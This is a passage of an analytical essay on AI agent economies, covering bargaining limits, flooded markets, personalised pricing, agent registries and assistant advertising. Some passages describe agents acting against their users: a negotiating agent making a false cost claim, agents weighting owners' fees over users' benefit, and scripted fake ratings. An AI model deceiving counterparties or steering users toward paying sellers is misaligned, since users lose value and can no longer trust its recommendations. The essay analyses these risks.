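The lamp example assumed that the two sides could find a price between $8 and $14. In practice, only the seller knows she would accept $8 and only the buyer knows he would pay $14, so both have a reason to bluff. She may insist she can't go below $12, while he says he can't go above $9. If neither gives way, the sale fails even though the haggling was free.

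Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, considered one buyer and one seller who each know only their own valuation of an item, when either might value it more. They proved that no set of bargaining rules can guarantee that the item ends up with whoever values it more if both sides are free to walk away and no outsider contributes money.

The reason is that getting both sides to be honest requires paying the seller more than the buyer is charged. Suppose both sides report their valuations to a neutral program, which makes the sale whenever the buyer's is higher. The buyer will report honestly if his own report can't raise the price he pays, so the program charges him the least he could have reported and still got the lamp, which is the seller's $8. By the same logic, it pays the seller the most she could have reported and still made the sale, which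 is the buyer's $14. That leaves the program $6 short, which is the entire gain from the trade. It could charge both sides an entry fee to cover the gap, but a buyer who doesn't much want the lamp would refuse to pay, because he probably won't end up buying it.

Other rules can change the payments, but they can't close the gap on average. Letting people bluff doesn't help either, because for any kind of haggling, Myerson and Satterthwaite could construct a procedure with the same results in which people are honest. Their proof therefore also covers haggling between agents.

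They also worked out how much trade is possible in a simple case. Suppose each valuation is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $20. Under the best possible rules, the sale happens only if the buyer's valuation is at least $5 higher than the seller's. In one game that achieves this, both sides name a price at the same time and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. A seller with a valuation of $8 does best to ask for $10.33, and a buyer with a valuation of $14 does best to offer $11, so they trade at about $10.67. But a buyer who values the lamp at $12 would offer only $9.67, so the sale would fail even though this buyer values the lamp at $4 more than the seller does.

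In this case, about 44 percent of worthwhile sales fail, but they are the least valuable ones, so people lose only about 16 percent of the possible gains. Free bargaining would still be a big improvement, because when haggling costs each side $5, every sale worth less than $10 fails. The proof rules out a market where every worthwhile sale happens, but most of the optimists' case for cheap trades doesn't depend on that.

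The loss can be larger or smaller in other cases. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that it can be kept to half of the possible gains or less if the median seller's cost is below the median buyer's valuation. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (2015) drops the assumption that an extra dollar is always worth the same to a person, and finds that perfect trade is then sometimes possible. The loss also shrinks towards zero as a market gains more buyers and sellers of similar goods, because nobody can then gain much by bluffing. Agents that bring more buyers and sellers together would help reduce the loss.

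Krier's neighbourhood deals are harder, because the loss tends to grow with the number of people who must agree. He argues that owners in his bargaining club do best to be honest about the lowest payment they would accept, since they all receive the same payment and exaggerating only risks losing the deal. But if everyone must agree, the payment has to satisfy the owner with the highest minimum, and that owner can push it up by exaggerating. The developer could instead name a payment and the owners could vote yes or no, but then the developer would have a reason to offer too little, and some good projects would fail.

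When valuations are hidden, starting rights also matter more than they did for the confectioner and the doctor. McKelvey and Page (2000), in *Status Quo Bias in Bargaining*, found that under certain assumptions even the best possible procedure leaves things as they are too often. An 11 p.m. curfew would therefore affect both how much noise there is and who pays for it. Krier accepts that starting rights affect the outcome, but for other reasons. Poor people may sell their rights cheaply because they need the cash, and people often demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it.

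Bargaining can fail even when it is effortless and nobody hides information. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) describes firms that would all benefit from an agreement to automate less. But each firm would gain even more by automating while the others held back, so the agreement would fall apart no matter how easy it was to negotiate.

Experiments with AI agents show the same losses. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), even the strongest agents failed to capture some of the gains from trade. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) includes a negotiation with a false claim about costs. The selling agent rejected a final price that would have left it 3.6 points better off and the buyer 0.6 points better off, so neither got anything.

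Krier's general reply is that Coase's ideal of free bargaining is useful because it shows which obstacles to work on, and that AI may make new institutions possible. Economists are still looking for such institutions. In *The Quiet Hand of Regulation*, Andrei and Garlappi (2025) designed payments for harms such as pollution. The payments depend on how far each participant's behaviour differs from the average and on results that everyone can observe, and they don't require anyone to reveal private information. Shahidi and colleagues, more modestly, accept that markets can work badly when people have different information, and want economists to design better markets.

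### Flooded markets

Agents can also make bargaining too easy. Suppose that a job application takes an hour, so people apply for the ten jobs they most want, and an employer gets 50 applications. If an agent can submit an application for a few cents, people might apply for a thousand jobs each, and the employer would get 5,000 applications. Each applicant is acting sensibly, but Shahidi and colleagues worry that this congestion will make it harder for employers to pick the right person.

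The employer has lost time and also a useful signal of which applicants really want the job. A commenter on Krier's essay pointed out that some transaction costs help because people's willingness to bear them shows what they really want. An applicant who spends an hour on a cover letter, for example, probably wants that job. The commenter thought AI interviewers might help employers cope, but expected an arms race.

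Something similar can happen in negotiations. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a dozen agents that ask a creator's agent for a licence at the same moment. The creator's agent assumes that demand is high and raises the price, and the other agents all refuse. Fixed rules can also clash. If one agent offers a discount only after three refusals, and the other stops negotiating after two, they will never agree.

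Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to restore some of the friction that agents remove, for instance by charging for each post. Cloudflare already lets websites charge agents for reading their pages. A charge of 50 cents per application would cost someone who applies for ten jobs $5, and someone who applies for a thousand $500. A fee wastes less than paperwork does, because someone else can use the money, while an hour spent on paperwork is lost. The disadvantage is that $5 matters more to an unemployed applicant than to a rich one.

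A platform could instead limit the number of applications per person, but it would have to verify that each account belongs to a different person. Banning an account does little good if its owner can open another. Shahidi and colleagues discuss a system that identifies people by scanning their irises, but it would work well only if most people joined. Gale and Shapley's matching procedure might work better for jobs, because each applicant submits one ranking and gains nothing by flooding employers with applications.

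### A price for each buyer

Sellers will have agents too, and could use them to work out how much each buyer is willing to pay. Suppose a shop can get lamps for $8 each, and three customers value them at $14, $12 and $9. If it has to charge everyone the same price, its most profitable price is $12. It sells two lamps and makes a profit of $8, the first customer gains $2, and the third goes without. If it knows what each customer would pay, it can charge $14, $12 and $9. It sells three lamps and makes a profit of $11, and the customers gain nothing.

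The total gain has risen from $10 to $11, so the market has improved by the usual economic measure, but the customers are $2 worse off. Shahidi and colleagues think personal prices could reduce the waste caused by missing information, but that sellers could also use them to exploit people.

One of their replies is that a buyer's agent can keep quiet about what its user would pay. That protects the user's share of the gain but brings back the problem of hidden valuations. The buyer who valued the lamp at $12 missed out because the seller didn't know his valuation. If she had known it, she could have charged him $11.99, and he would have got the lamp and gained one cent.

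Competition is the better protection, because a shop can't charge $14 for a lamp if the customer's agent finds the same one next door for $9. However, Shahidi and colleagues note that many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences in this way, and it largely didn't. They suggest this is because searching still took time, and people's time became more valuable as they became more productive. Agents would remove that obstacle, but they might also match products to individual tastes so well that buyers see fewer acceptable substitutes, which would let sellers charge more. Sellers may also make their prices harder to compare.

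Krier expects competition between agents to help, because users can easily leave a provider whose agent serves them badly, but they first have to notice the bad service. In Anthropic's Project Deal, where agents traded employees' belongings, people with weaker agents got worse deals without realising it. Users may find a bad deal even harder to spot if their agent's provider takes fees from sellers.

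## The view that agent markets must be designed before they grow

Tomašev and colleagues want limits in place before trading starts, because agents can make thousands of decisions in the time a person needs to look at one. Optimists would rely on competition instead. Tomašev and colleagues point to the 2010 flash crash as a warning. Automated trading helped cause share prices to fall sharply within minutes.

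### Planned or unplanned, open or sealed

Tomašev and colleagues classify agent economies by whether anyone planned them and by how permeable they are. That gives four combinations:

| | Permeable | Sealed |
|---|---|---|
| **Unplanned** | Agents buy from ordinary shops with ordinary money | Agents swap computing credits among themselves, and nobody has built a way to cash them in |
| **Planned** | A city lets the agents of its delivery vehicles trade road slots under supervision while they deliver real parcels | Researchers let agents trade play money in a simulation |

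Sealing is a matter of degree, because a market with no connection to people would be useless to them.

They expect an unplanned, permeable economy by default, because permeability results from everyone's choices and no single company controls it. Suppose ten firms run agents, and each can earn an extra $1 million by letting its agents trade in dollars. Each firm that does so also adds $300,000 to the expected crash losses of every one of the ten, including itself. Connecting therefore leaves a firm $700,000 better off whatever the others do, so all ten connect. Each then gains $1 million but has expected losses of $3 million. They would all be better off if none had connected, but a firm that held back alone would have expected losses of $2.7 million and no gain to offset them.

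The x402 payments described earlier fit this prediction, because USDC is easy to exchange for dollars.

### Money that only agents use

Giving agents their own currency can make the boundary less permeable. If the city's delivery vehicles pay each other for road slots in tokens, and a fault makes the price of a slot jump a thousandfold, parcels arrive late but no bank account loses money. If they paid in dollars, they could spend their owners' money in seconds. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest separate currencies for separate purposes, so that a failure in one is less likely to spread.

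Tokens are worth money if they buy anything useful. If 100 tokens buy an hour of computing that costs $5 elsewhere, somebody will offer $4 in cash for them. Once such deals are common, a crash in the token's price costs people real money.

Tomašev and colleagues accept that some exchange is necessary and want rules and human oversight where it happens. They also discuss community currencies, which local groups issue for local purposes. Some designers would prevent these currencies from being exchanged, or allow it only up to a low limit. But a limit on official exchange doesn't stop private deals. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) calls the tension between safety and usefulness "the leakage problem", and favours a permeable market with monitored gates over a completely sealed one.

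Strict limits could even make things worse. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) warn that an agent shut out of ordinary finance might turn to cryptocurrency, where nobody checks identities and payments are hard to reverse. They suggest that AI companies train agents to refuse cryptocurrency unless a human has explicitly told them to use it. That might restrain an ordinary agent, but it wouldn't restrain one whose owner has retrained it not to refuse.

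### An auction with equal budgets

Tomašev and colleagues also want to stop agent markets from favouring the rich. They borrow an idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who proposed dividing resources by an auction in which everyone starts with the same amount to spend. The result passes his "envy test" if nobody would prefer someone else's purchases and leftover money to their own.

Say Ruth and Omar get 100 tokens each, and their agents bid for a dataset and an hour of fast computing. Each agent bids what an item is worth to its user, and the winner pays its own bid.

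| | Bid for the dataset | Bid for the computing | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's agent | 70 | 30 | 30 |
| Omar's agent | 40 | 60 | 40 |

Ruth wins the dataset and Omar wins the computing, so each gets the good they wanted more. Ruth values her dataset and 30 leftover tokens at 100, and would value Omar's computing and 40 tokens at only 70. Omar values his own share at 100 and Ruth's at 70, so neither would swap.

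Suppose Ruth had a better agent, which has studied Omar's past bids and expects him to offer 40 for the dataset. It bids 41, leaving Ruth with 59 tokens instead of 30. Omar still wouldn't swap, since he values her share at 99 and his own at 100. Then a third good comes up that both of them value at 50. Omar has only 40 tokens, so Ruth's agent wins it for 41. She now has the dataset, the third good and 18 tokens. Omar values these at 108, more than his own share, so the auction fails the envy test. With her old agent, Ruth would have had only 30 tokens, Omar would have won the third good, and neither would have wanted to swap.

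A different payment rule doesn't solve the problem. *Agent Exchange* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) explains that online advertising exchanges typically charge the winner the second-highest bid. Under that rule, Ruth's agent would save nothing by guessing Omar's bid for the dataset. But it could bid 41 for the dataset and 59 for the computing. It would win the dataset for 40, and Omar would pay 59 for the computing instead of 30, leaving him with less for the next sale.

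Tomašev and colleagues concede that more capable agents may bid better, and that the auction ignores people who have no agent. They also imagine handing out new tokens from time to time. If everyone went back to 100 tokens before the third sale, Omar could bid his full 50, but nobody could save up for something that mattered a lot to them.

Equal budgets also require one account per person, because somebody who registered ten agents under false names would otherwise get 1,000 tokens. Tomašev and colleagues would therefore require proof of identity, either from iris scans or from already verified people who vouch for newcomers.

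### Paying agents to pursue public goals

Tokens could also reward work that no single customer would pay for. Tomašev and colleagues call markets built around such work "mission economies", an idea they take from the economist Mariana Mazzucato. One of the pilots they suggest is a university's electricity grid. Each building's agent might earn tokens by moving car charging and cooling to the night, and spend them when the building needs power at a busy hour. If the agent relied on another agent's weather forecast, that other agent should receive part of the reward.

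The university would have to specify the goal carefully. If it paid for lower meter readings, an agent could earn tokens by switching on a diesel generator.

Someone also has to choose the missions. Tomašev and colleagues report five published criticisms of mission policies in the human economy: governments treat complicated goals as simple, rely too much on control from the top, involve too few kinds of organisation, favour particular industries or technologies, and overlook side effects. They reply that missions should be chosen democratically and reward results instead of chosen methods, and that local goals are easier to agree on. This reply works for the campus, where people could agree on a goal in a meeting. But a climate mission might slow growth in poor countries, and people would have to decide how much of that to accept without any help from an agent market.

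### Identity, registration and enforcement

In all these schemes, agents have to deal with strangers. Tomašev and colleagues propose verifiable credentials, which are digitally signed statements about an agent. A marketplace might sign a statement that a seller's agent has completed 500 orders. The seller's agent can then show the statement to a buyer's agent, which checks the signature. Related cryptography would let the buyer's agent prove that it can afford a purchase without revealing its budget, which the seller could otherwise use to set the price.

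A signature shows who made a statement, but not whether it is true. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. Websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without, perhaps because the worst sites had the most to gain from a certificate.

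Hadfield and Koh point out that human markets depend on identity systems that people now take for granted. The Qin dynasty in China imposed legal surnames so that it could collect taxes. In ancient Athens, only registered citizens could own land or ask a court to enforce a contract. Firms today must register before they can sue or be sued, which makes trading partners more willing to sign contracts with them. AI agents have no equivalent system. Hadfield and Koh also raise the possibility of licensing agents that work in fields such as law and finance, much as governments license human professionals.

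They are less sure how long an agent's record should last. A permanent record discourages cheating, but it could shut out an agent for one accident or send all the business to a few agents with long histories.

Chan and colleagues compare the task to road safety. Training an AI model to behave well is like teaching people to drive, but roads also need traffic lights, speed cameras and number plates. They describe tools of three kinds:

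- Some connect an agent to a person or company that can answer for it, or certify facts about it.
- Others shape its dealings, such as separate channels for agent traffic, which a website could close during an attack without shutting out people, and escrow accounts that hold money until both sides have done their part.
- The rest deal with harm afterwards, through incident reports and ways to undo a transaction. Users may become careless if they can undo everything, so Chan and colleagues suggest charging them for the protection, as insurers do.

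The tools for dealing with harm are the least developed, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu describe an identity system that would need no new law. A registry would give each agent an identifier that works like a number plate. Other agents could see that somebody was responsible for the agent, but would learn who only if they had grounds to ask the registry. A seller of cheap data might not check at all, while a bank could demand to know the agent's principal and permissions. The system would also have to track copies, since an agent can split into many versions or exist for only 20 milliseconds.

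### What happened when anyone could register

One identity system for agents, ERC-8004, has been running since January 2026. It is a protocol for public blockchain registries where anyone can list an agent and almost anyone can rate it. By 13 May, people had registered 173,473 agents on the three blockchains that Xiong and colleagues examined. Only 3 percent of the agents on Ethereum, 4 percent on BNB Smart Chain and 15 percent on Base had a valid registration file that listed at least one service.

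The ratings were even less informative. Reviewers used the same field for scores out of 5, scores out of 100 and dollars of revenue, and the protocol's summary takes a plain average of them all. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought its average to zero. Even if the registry capped ratings at 100, one more top rating would lift the typical agent above 90. Submitting a rating on Base costs about a quarter of a cent, while the median agent there had received 70 cents in payments.

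The protocol forbids owners to rate their own agents, but an owner can get around this by opening a new wallet. Xiong and colleagues therefore looked for reviewers whose first funds came from the same source, and flagged 90.6 percent of reviewers on Base. Without the flagged reviewers' ratings, 86.8 percent of the rated agents on Base would have no ratings left, compared with 15.8 percent on Ethereum. As with x402 payments, a shared source of funds does not prove fakery, but the largest groups also moved from agent to agent giving the same scores with the same labels, as a script would.

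Xiong and colleagues recommend using medians, requiring evidence of a real transaction, and making it more expensive to influence a score when more money depends on it. Evidence of payment wouldn't help much by itself, because operators could pay themselves through x402 and attach the evidence to fake reviews. Buyers' software might catch some of these reviews. In *Agent Bazaar* (2026), a simulated market where one deceptive seller runs many identities, sceptical "guardian" agents detect and reject the group.

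ERC-8004 is an awkward case for people who want markets designed in advance, because its registry was designed and still failed. The designers warned that unfiltered average ratings were easy to manipulate, but expected other people to build filters later. They also didn't require each agent to be linked to a person or company that a court could reach, which Hadfield and Koh consider as a basis for accountability. The failure is therefore evidence against open registration with safeguards left for later, but much weaker evidence about registration backed by law. Xiong and colleagues did not establish whether anyone lost money by relying on the ratings.

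### Changing the rules in a test market

Researchers can try out rules before anyone depends on them. In *Diagon*, Liu, Shang and Jin (2026) built a simulated market for 25 agents running on five AI models. Each agent hires others for tasks such as data analysis and also bids to do tasks for them. The hiring agent must pay at least half the agreed price, and decides whether to pay the rest after seeing the result. Every six rounds, the market removes the poorest agent and copies the richest.

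When the agents traded, the value of the work minus its computing cost was 1.58 times as high per completed task as when they did their own tasks. But 14 percent of adequate work earned less than 95 percent of the agreed price, because agents were poor judges of middling work. Each contract also had to include ten similar pieces of work, because a single piece could not cover the cost of the computing that agents used to bid, choose and evaluate. This is a problem for optimists who expect agents to make very small deals worthwhile.

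Liu and colleagues then changed one condition at a time. When they told agents which family of AI model they were dealing with, trade between families fell sharply, and neither the quality of the work nor the agents' wealth improved as expected. The standard agent profile proposed by Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu could cause the same problem because it would include the underlying model. A registry could avoid this by showing traders that someone is responsible for an agent without revealing its model, though a buyer might have good reasons to want that information.

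Replacing agents six times as fast lowered both quality and wealth, so harsher competition did not improve this market. Telling agents to be honest did not consistently reduce payment problems.

The agents ran on small, inexpensive models, and the researchers set the reward for each task at several times its usual cost, so the effects could be much larger or smaller in a real market. Still, more information and more competition, which both sound sensible, had bad results that few people would have predicted. This supports testing rules first more than it supports any particular rule.

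### Who goes first, and who benefits

Sealing a market requires firms to cooperate, but the market is open because they don't. The ten firms in the earlier example would all have to stay disconnected, and each would profit by breaking the agreement. As a partial answer, Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents might choose to use a supervised market if it has better records and safer payments. They also expect the rules to differ by industry. Agents might have to pass tests in a sealed market before doing risky work, while low-risk trades stay open. Some protections don't need every firm to join. Chan and colleagues note that a firm benefits from being able to review and undo its own agents' actions even if no other firm can.

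Governments could make it illegal to deal with unregistered agents, a measure Tomašev and colleagues mention. But a large company can afford registration and certification more easily than a new one, and its engineers may help write the standards. Chan and colleagues warn that companies could build protocols to suit themselves. A business that earns its money from advertising might prefer a protocol that makes it hard for agents to block advertisements. Once most firms use a protocol, a better one has trouble attracting users.

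Tomašev and colleagues want open standards that let any company's agents trade with any other's. Waiting also risks lock-in, because big companies will set the rules if nobody else does. Liu and colleagues expect those rules to be costly to change once firms have built software and trading histories around them. Early rules carry the greatest risk of lock-in if a government makes one company's protocol compulsory. The risk is smaller if the government requires only that someone be responsible for each agent and leaves the choice of technology open.

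Some useful rules may appear without any plan. GovAI's *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?* argues that developers have their own reasons to build reputation systems and ways for agents to make binding promises, because both make agents more useful. *AI Agent Economics* (2026) suggests that agents which depend on shared resources may develop institutions of their own. Diagon offers slight evidence of this, since its agents formed two-way trading relationships far more often than chance would produce, though they still underpaid for good work.

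Tomašev and colleagues want to start with small supervised pilots, for instance to share out water in one farming district. A pilot could show whether the auctions work, how quickly people find ways to turn tokens into cash, and whether they accept the results, but not whether rival firms would keep a market sealed, because a pilot's organiser controls the boundary.

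## The view that companies will use agents to steer their users

Even in a well-designed market, the company that supplies an agent has a lot of power, because it decides which sellers the agent contacts, how the agent compares them and which one it recommends. People who expect companies to steer their users think the companies will sell this influence, as search engines and booking sites already do.

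Agents could make influence over users' choices more valuable. A search engine can put a paid result at the top of the page, but the user still sees the results below it. An agent may show a traveller only one hotel, or book one without showing her any. The order in which the agent receives offers may matter too. In Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market, GPT-4o took the first offer it received every time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 93 percent of the time. Newer models may compare offers more carefully, but if they don't, a company that controls the order of offers could sell the first position.

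### From attention to intentions

Yaqub Chaudhary and Jonnie Penn of the University of Cambridge gave this worry a name in 2024, when they predicted an "intention economy", which they defined as "a digital marketplace for commodified signals of 'intent'" (quoted in Fast Company Middle East).

Websites have long sold their users' attention. They guess from a person's clicks that she might want a holiday, then sell advertising space on the pages she sees. A person talking to an assistant reveals much more, including her dates, her budget, who is coming and what went wrong last year. Chaudhary and Penn expect companies to use such conversations to forecast what users will do, and then to sell the chance to influence it. Their abstract, which appears in The Living Library's *Beware the Intention Economy*, gives choosing a hotel and choosing a political candidate as examples. It also warns that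 these tools could affect what people "want to want", so the prediction covers changes in people's preferences as well as single choices.

Some of the evidence for this view is thin. Its proponents cite a 2023 blog post in which OpenAI asked for data that expresses human intention, according to *AI-driven ‘intention economy’ might manipulate user decisions*. But a company would want such data anyway to train a model that understands requests.

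Advertising in ChatGPT, which began about 13 months after they published, is better evidence. OpenAI chooses ads partly by the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats. But it gives advertisers only totals, such as the number of clicks, so they can pay to reach people who are making a decision without learning what those people plan. Chaudhary's prediction that companies would "sell our desires before we have even fully comprehended what they are" goes much further than showing an ad for meal kits beside a recipe request.

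Rothschild and colleagues start from a similar observation but are more optimistic. They argue that once agents can consider millions of businesses, honest feedback from people about what they bought will replace attention as the scarce resource. In this "preference economy", as they call it, businesses might offer early customers better prices in return for their opinions. Companies learn far more about what people want in both forecasts, but in this one people get something in return for the information.

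### Four ways to pay for an agent

Somebody has to pay for the computing, and each source of money gives the agent's owner a different temptation.

| Source of revenue | What earns the owner more | Temptation |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions | Users who renew and cost little to serve | Search less thoroughly than the task deserves, and make it hard to leave |
| Advertising | More views and clicks | Prolong conversations, and turn them towards things that advertisers sell |
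| Commission on sales | More purchases, at higher prices | Recommend buying over waiting, and sellers who pay over sellers who don't |
| Preferred placement | Sellers who fear that nobody will see them | Rank paying sellers higher, and make unpaid listings harder to find |

A subscription comes closest to aligning the owner's interests with the user's, since she is the one paying. A commission at least depends on her completing a purchase, but if it is a percentage, the owner earns more when she buys expensive goods. At 5 percent, a $1,000 hotel booking earns the owner $50 and a $1,400 booking earns $70.

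*Agentic Web* (2025), by contrast, describes advertising as ill-suited to a web full of agents, because it depends on people looking at ads, and expects agents to push businesses towards more direct forms of payment. That seems right for a banner on a hotel's website, which an agent can ignore, but it is less convincing for an ad inside the assistant, where a person still reads the screen.

### How a fee changes the recommendation

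Imagine an agent choosing between two products. After paying for it, the user would be $10 better off with product A and $8 better off with product B. The seller of A pays the agent's owner $2 per sale, and the seller of B pays $5. Let *w* be the amount of user benefit that the agent treats as equal to one dollar of fees. It then compares

A: 10 + 2w  with  B: 8 + 5w

and picks B if 3*w* is more than 2, which means *w* is above two thirds.

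At *w* = 0 the agent is loyal and ignores fees. At *w* = 1 the owner values its own dollar and the user's dollar equally, and the agent already picks the worse product, so the owner doesn't need to be especially greedy for this to happen. A company that tests several versions of its agent and keeps the one with the best mix of satisfied users and revenue ends up with some value of *w*, even if nobody chose one.

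Sellers will respond to this. At *w* = 0.5 the agent picks A, by 11 to 10.5, but the seller of B could win by raising its fee above $6. If it offered $7, the seller of A would have to pay just over $3 to get the sale back. The user would then get the right product, but its seller would be paying about a dollar more than before and might add that to the price. Fees can therefore cost users money even when the agent recommends the right product.

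The economists Roman Inderst and Marco Ottaviani studied the human version of this problem, in which financial advisers take commissions from the firms whose products they recommend. In *How (Not) to Pay for Advice* (2012), they found that commissions can be a useful way to pay advisers for finding out which product suits a customer, as long as customers allow for the adviser's bias. Customers who believe the advice is unbiased pay high prices, which fund high commissions.

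An AI agent doesn't need a commission to motivate it, although its owner still needs a reason to pay for a thorough search. The case for commissions is therefore weaker for agents than for human advisers, but the risk to trusting customers is the same.

In *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks* (2012), Inderst and Ottaviani show that capping commissions or requiring their disclosure can backfire, and they don't conclude that governments should simply ban commissions. A seller with low costs can afford a larger commission, so commissions sometimes direct customers to the firm that can supply them most cheaply.

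### Bidding on words

A fee per sale influences which product the agent picks. Advertisers could also pay to influence the words an assistant writes. Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues designed an auction for this in *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (2023). They intended it for space set aside for commercial content, such as part of a web page or a chatbot's screen.

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability and draws one at random. In the auction, each advertiser brings its own model and a bid, and the auctioneer averages the models' probabilities, weighted by the bids. With two advertisers, the probability of a token *t* is

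q(t) = [b₁ · p₁(t) + b₂ · p₂(t)] / (b₁ + b₂)

where *b* is an advertiser's bid and *p* is the probability that its model gives to *t*.

For example, an airline might bid 3 cents and a resort 1 cent when the next word must be "fly" or "stay". The airline's model gives "fly" a probability of 80 percent, and the resort's gives it 20 percent. The average, weighted by the bids, is 65 percent. The auctioneer draws a random number between 0 and 1 and writes "fly" if the number is below 0.65.

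The airline pays the lowest bid that would have produced the same word. If the number is 0.5, it pays 1 cent, because with equal bids the probability of "fly" is 50 percent. If the number is 0.1, "fly" would have appeared even if the airline had bid nothing, so it pays nothing.

Dütting and colleagues tried the averaging on a version of Google's Bard, with two invented brands called Alpha Airlines and Beta Resort. When Alpha made all the bids, the ad mentioned only Alpha. When Alpha's share of the total was between 40 and 75 percent, the ad mentioned both brands. At 25 percent, it mentioned only Beta. One joint ad offered a week at the resort for $1,000, although the instructions gave no price. When Beta Resort and a competitor called Gamma Hotel made nearly equal bids, the model wrote about a "Gamma Resort" and a "Beta Hotel", which belonged to neither advertiser. The model wasn't trained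 for the task, so some of these mistakes may be easy to fix, but a made-up price is a serious fault in an ad.

Bidding word by word has another weakness. An advertiser might pay for a whole sentence about cheap flights to Hawaii and then lose the bid for the next word, which was its own name. Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024), in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*, therefore score complete replies. Their auction aims to maximise

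τ · log π(y|x) + Σ rᵢ(x, y)

Here *x* is the user's request and *y* is a possible reply. The first term stands in for the user's interest, and is higher for replies the model would be likely to give without advertisers. The second adds up what the reply is worth to each advertiser. This is close to the fee model, but τ (tau) has the opposite effect to *w*. The higher τ is, the less advertisers can move the reply away from what the user would have got without them. The company that runs the auction chooses τ.

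No company is known to run an open auction for placing sponsored content in the text its assistant generates. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, checked the official documents of the main assistants in May 2026 and found no public description of such an auction. Companies were selling separate, labelled ads.

### Muse and the fee on sales

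Meta, which earns most of its money from advertising, launched its personal agent, Muse, on 8 September 2026 (Meta, *Introducing Muse*, 2026). Muse reads its user's email, books travel, negotiates and pays with the user's card. Two weeks later it was the top app in Apple's App Store, ahead of ChatGPT, according to CBS News' *Meta's Muse personal agent is a hit* (2026).

According to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, Meta's chief executive told investors on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up a Muse agent, and that a quarter of them used it daily. He said shopping was the most common use, and the average purchase was over $200. Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale. Consumers pay nothing unless they want more usage or more advanced models.

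Zuckerberg also said that Meta's existing apps earn several hundred dollars a year from each American user, and that he expects Muse to earn more. If the fee were 5 percent, Meta would make $10 on a $200 purchase, and would need 30 such purchases a year to make $300 from one person. Meta would therefore have a strong reason to want people to buy often. Muse is also expensive to run, and in the third quarter Meta spent $2.1 billion more cash than it took in.

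Meta has promised that Muse will contain no ads and that its advertising systems will not receive users' conversations. Constantin (2026), in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates*, calls these promises a policy rather than a property of the system, since Meta could change them. Meta plans a confidential version in which it cannot see what happens in a user's workspace.

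That would make the privacy promise much stronger, but Muse could keep every conversation secret and still favour sellers who pay the fee. If all sellers pay the same rate, Meta has no reason to prefer one of two hotels with the same price, although it still gains when the user picks a more expensive hotel and loses when they book with a seller outside the scheme. If sellers can offer a higher rate to get more sales, Muse is in the same position as the agent choosing between A and B. Asking users to approve each purchase wouldn't reveal this bias, because they see the total for the coat Muse found but not the better coat it left out.

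### Advertising and checkout in other assistants

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Testing Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), adults see ads on the Free and Go plans but not on Plus, Pro or the business plans. Free users can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day. OpenAI labels the ads, keeps them separate from the answer, and says they don't influence it.

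ChatGPT's advertising business has grown quickly. By the end of August it was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by 21 October more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and the ads were available in 89 countries.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how OpenAI picks an ad. One system turns the conversation into search queries and looks for matching ads, while a language model reads the chat and suggests candidates. An auction determines which ad appears and what the advertiser pays, and another model then writes a neutral introduction. The models and code that write ChatGPT's answers are separate from the ad system. If that separation holds, the answers have a *w* of zero.

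Critics doubt that OpenAI's promise about ChatGPT's answers will last. In January OpenAI also promised not to optimise for the time people spend in ChatGPT, and Reece (2026), a software developer, replied that once a company makes money from ads, "it's hard not to optimize for more ads." OpenAI has already loosened some of its limits on ads. In February it kept them away from conversations about sensitive or regulated topics such as health. *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reports that by August the company accepted some health and finance advertisers and had changed its rules four times since March. OpenAI had said from the start that it would expand the test, and none of these changes altered the promise about answers. But they show how quickly a company can revise a policy that only it enforces.

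Advertisers can't check much either, because they can't see the queries OpenAI's system writes to match their ads (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads*).

Other companies had made different choices by May 2026, when Qiu and Mei compared them:

| Assistant | Advertising | Shopping and checkout |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Labelled ads below the answer | Instant Checkout |
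| Google's AI search | Ads above, below and in some countries within AI Overviews, its summaries of search results | Shopping in AI Mode, and a protocol for purchases by agents |
| Microsoft Copilot | Ads below the answer, chosen using the whole conversation | Copilot Checkout |
| Perplexity | Advertisers cannot pay to appear among the products | Instant Buy |

Anthropic has ruled out advertising in Claude. It says that Claude will not show sponsored links, that advertisers will not influence its answers, and that Claude will not place products in its answers unless the user asks about products.

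Amazon competes with ChatGPT and also advertises in it. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Amazon Owns the Buyer, OpenAI Owns the Moment*, Amazon barred OpenAI's assistant from reading its catalogue while it built its own shopping assistant, but still became the top retail advertiser in ChatGPT. Since 10 September, Amazon has also sold ChatGPT ads to some other American businesses, though OpenAI decides which of those ads appear.

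### Closed platforms and an open web of agents

Whether companies can steer people for long depends partly on whom an agent can deal with. At one extreme are walled gardens, closed platforms whose owners decide which sellers an agent may contact. At the other is the open web of agents that Rothschild and colleagues describe, in which any agent can deal with any other, much as any browser can open any website.

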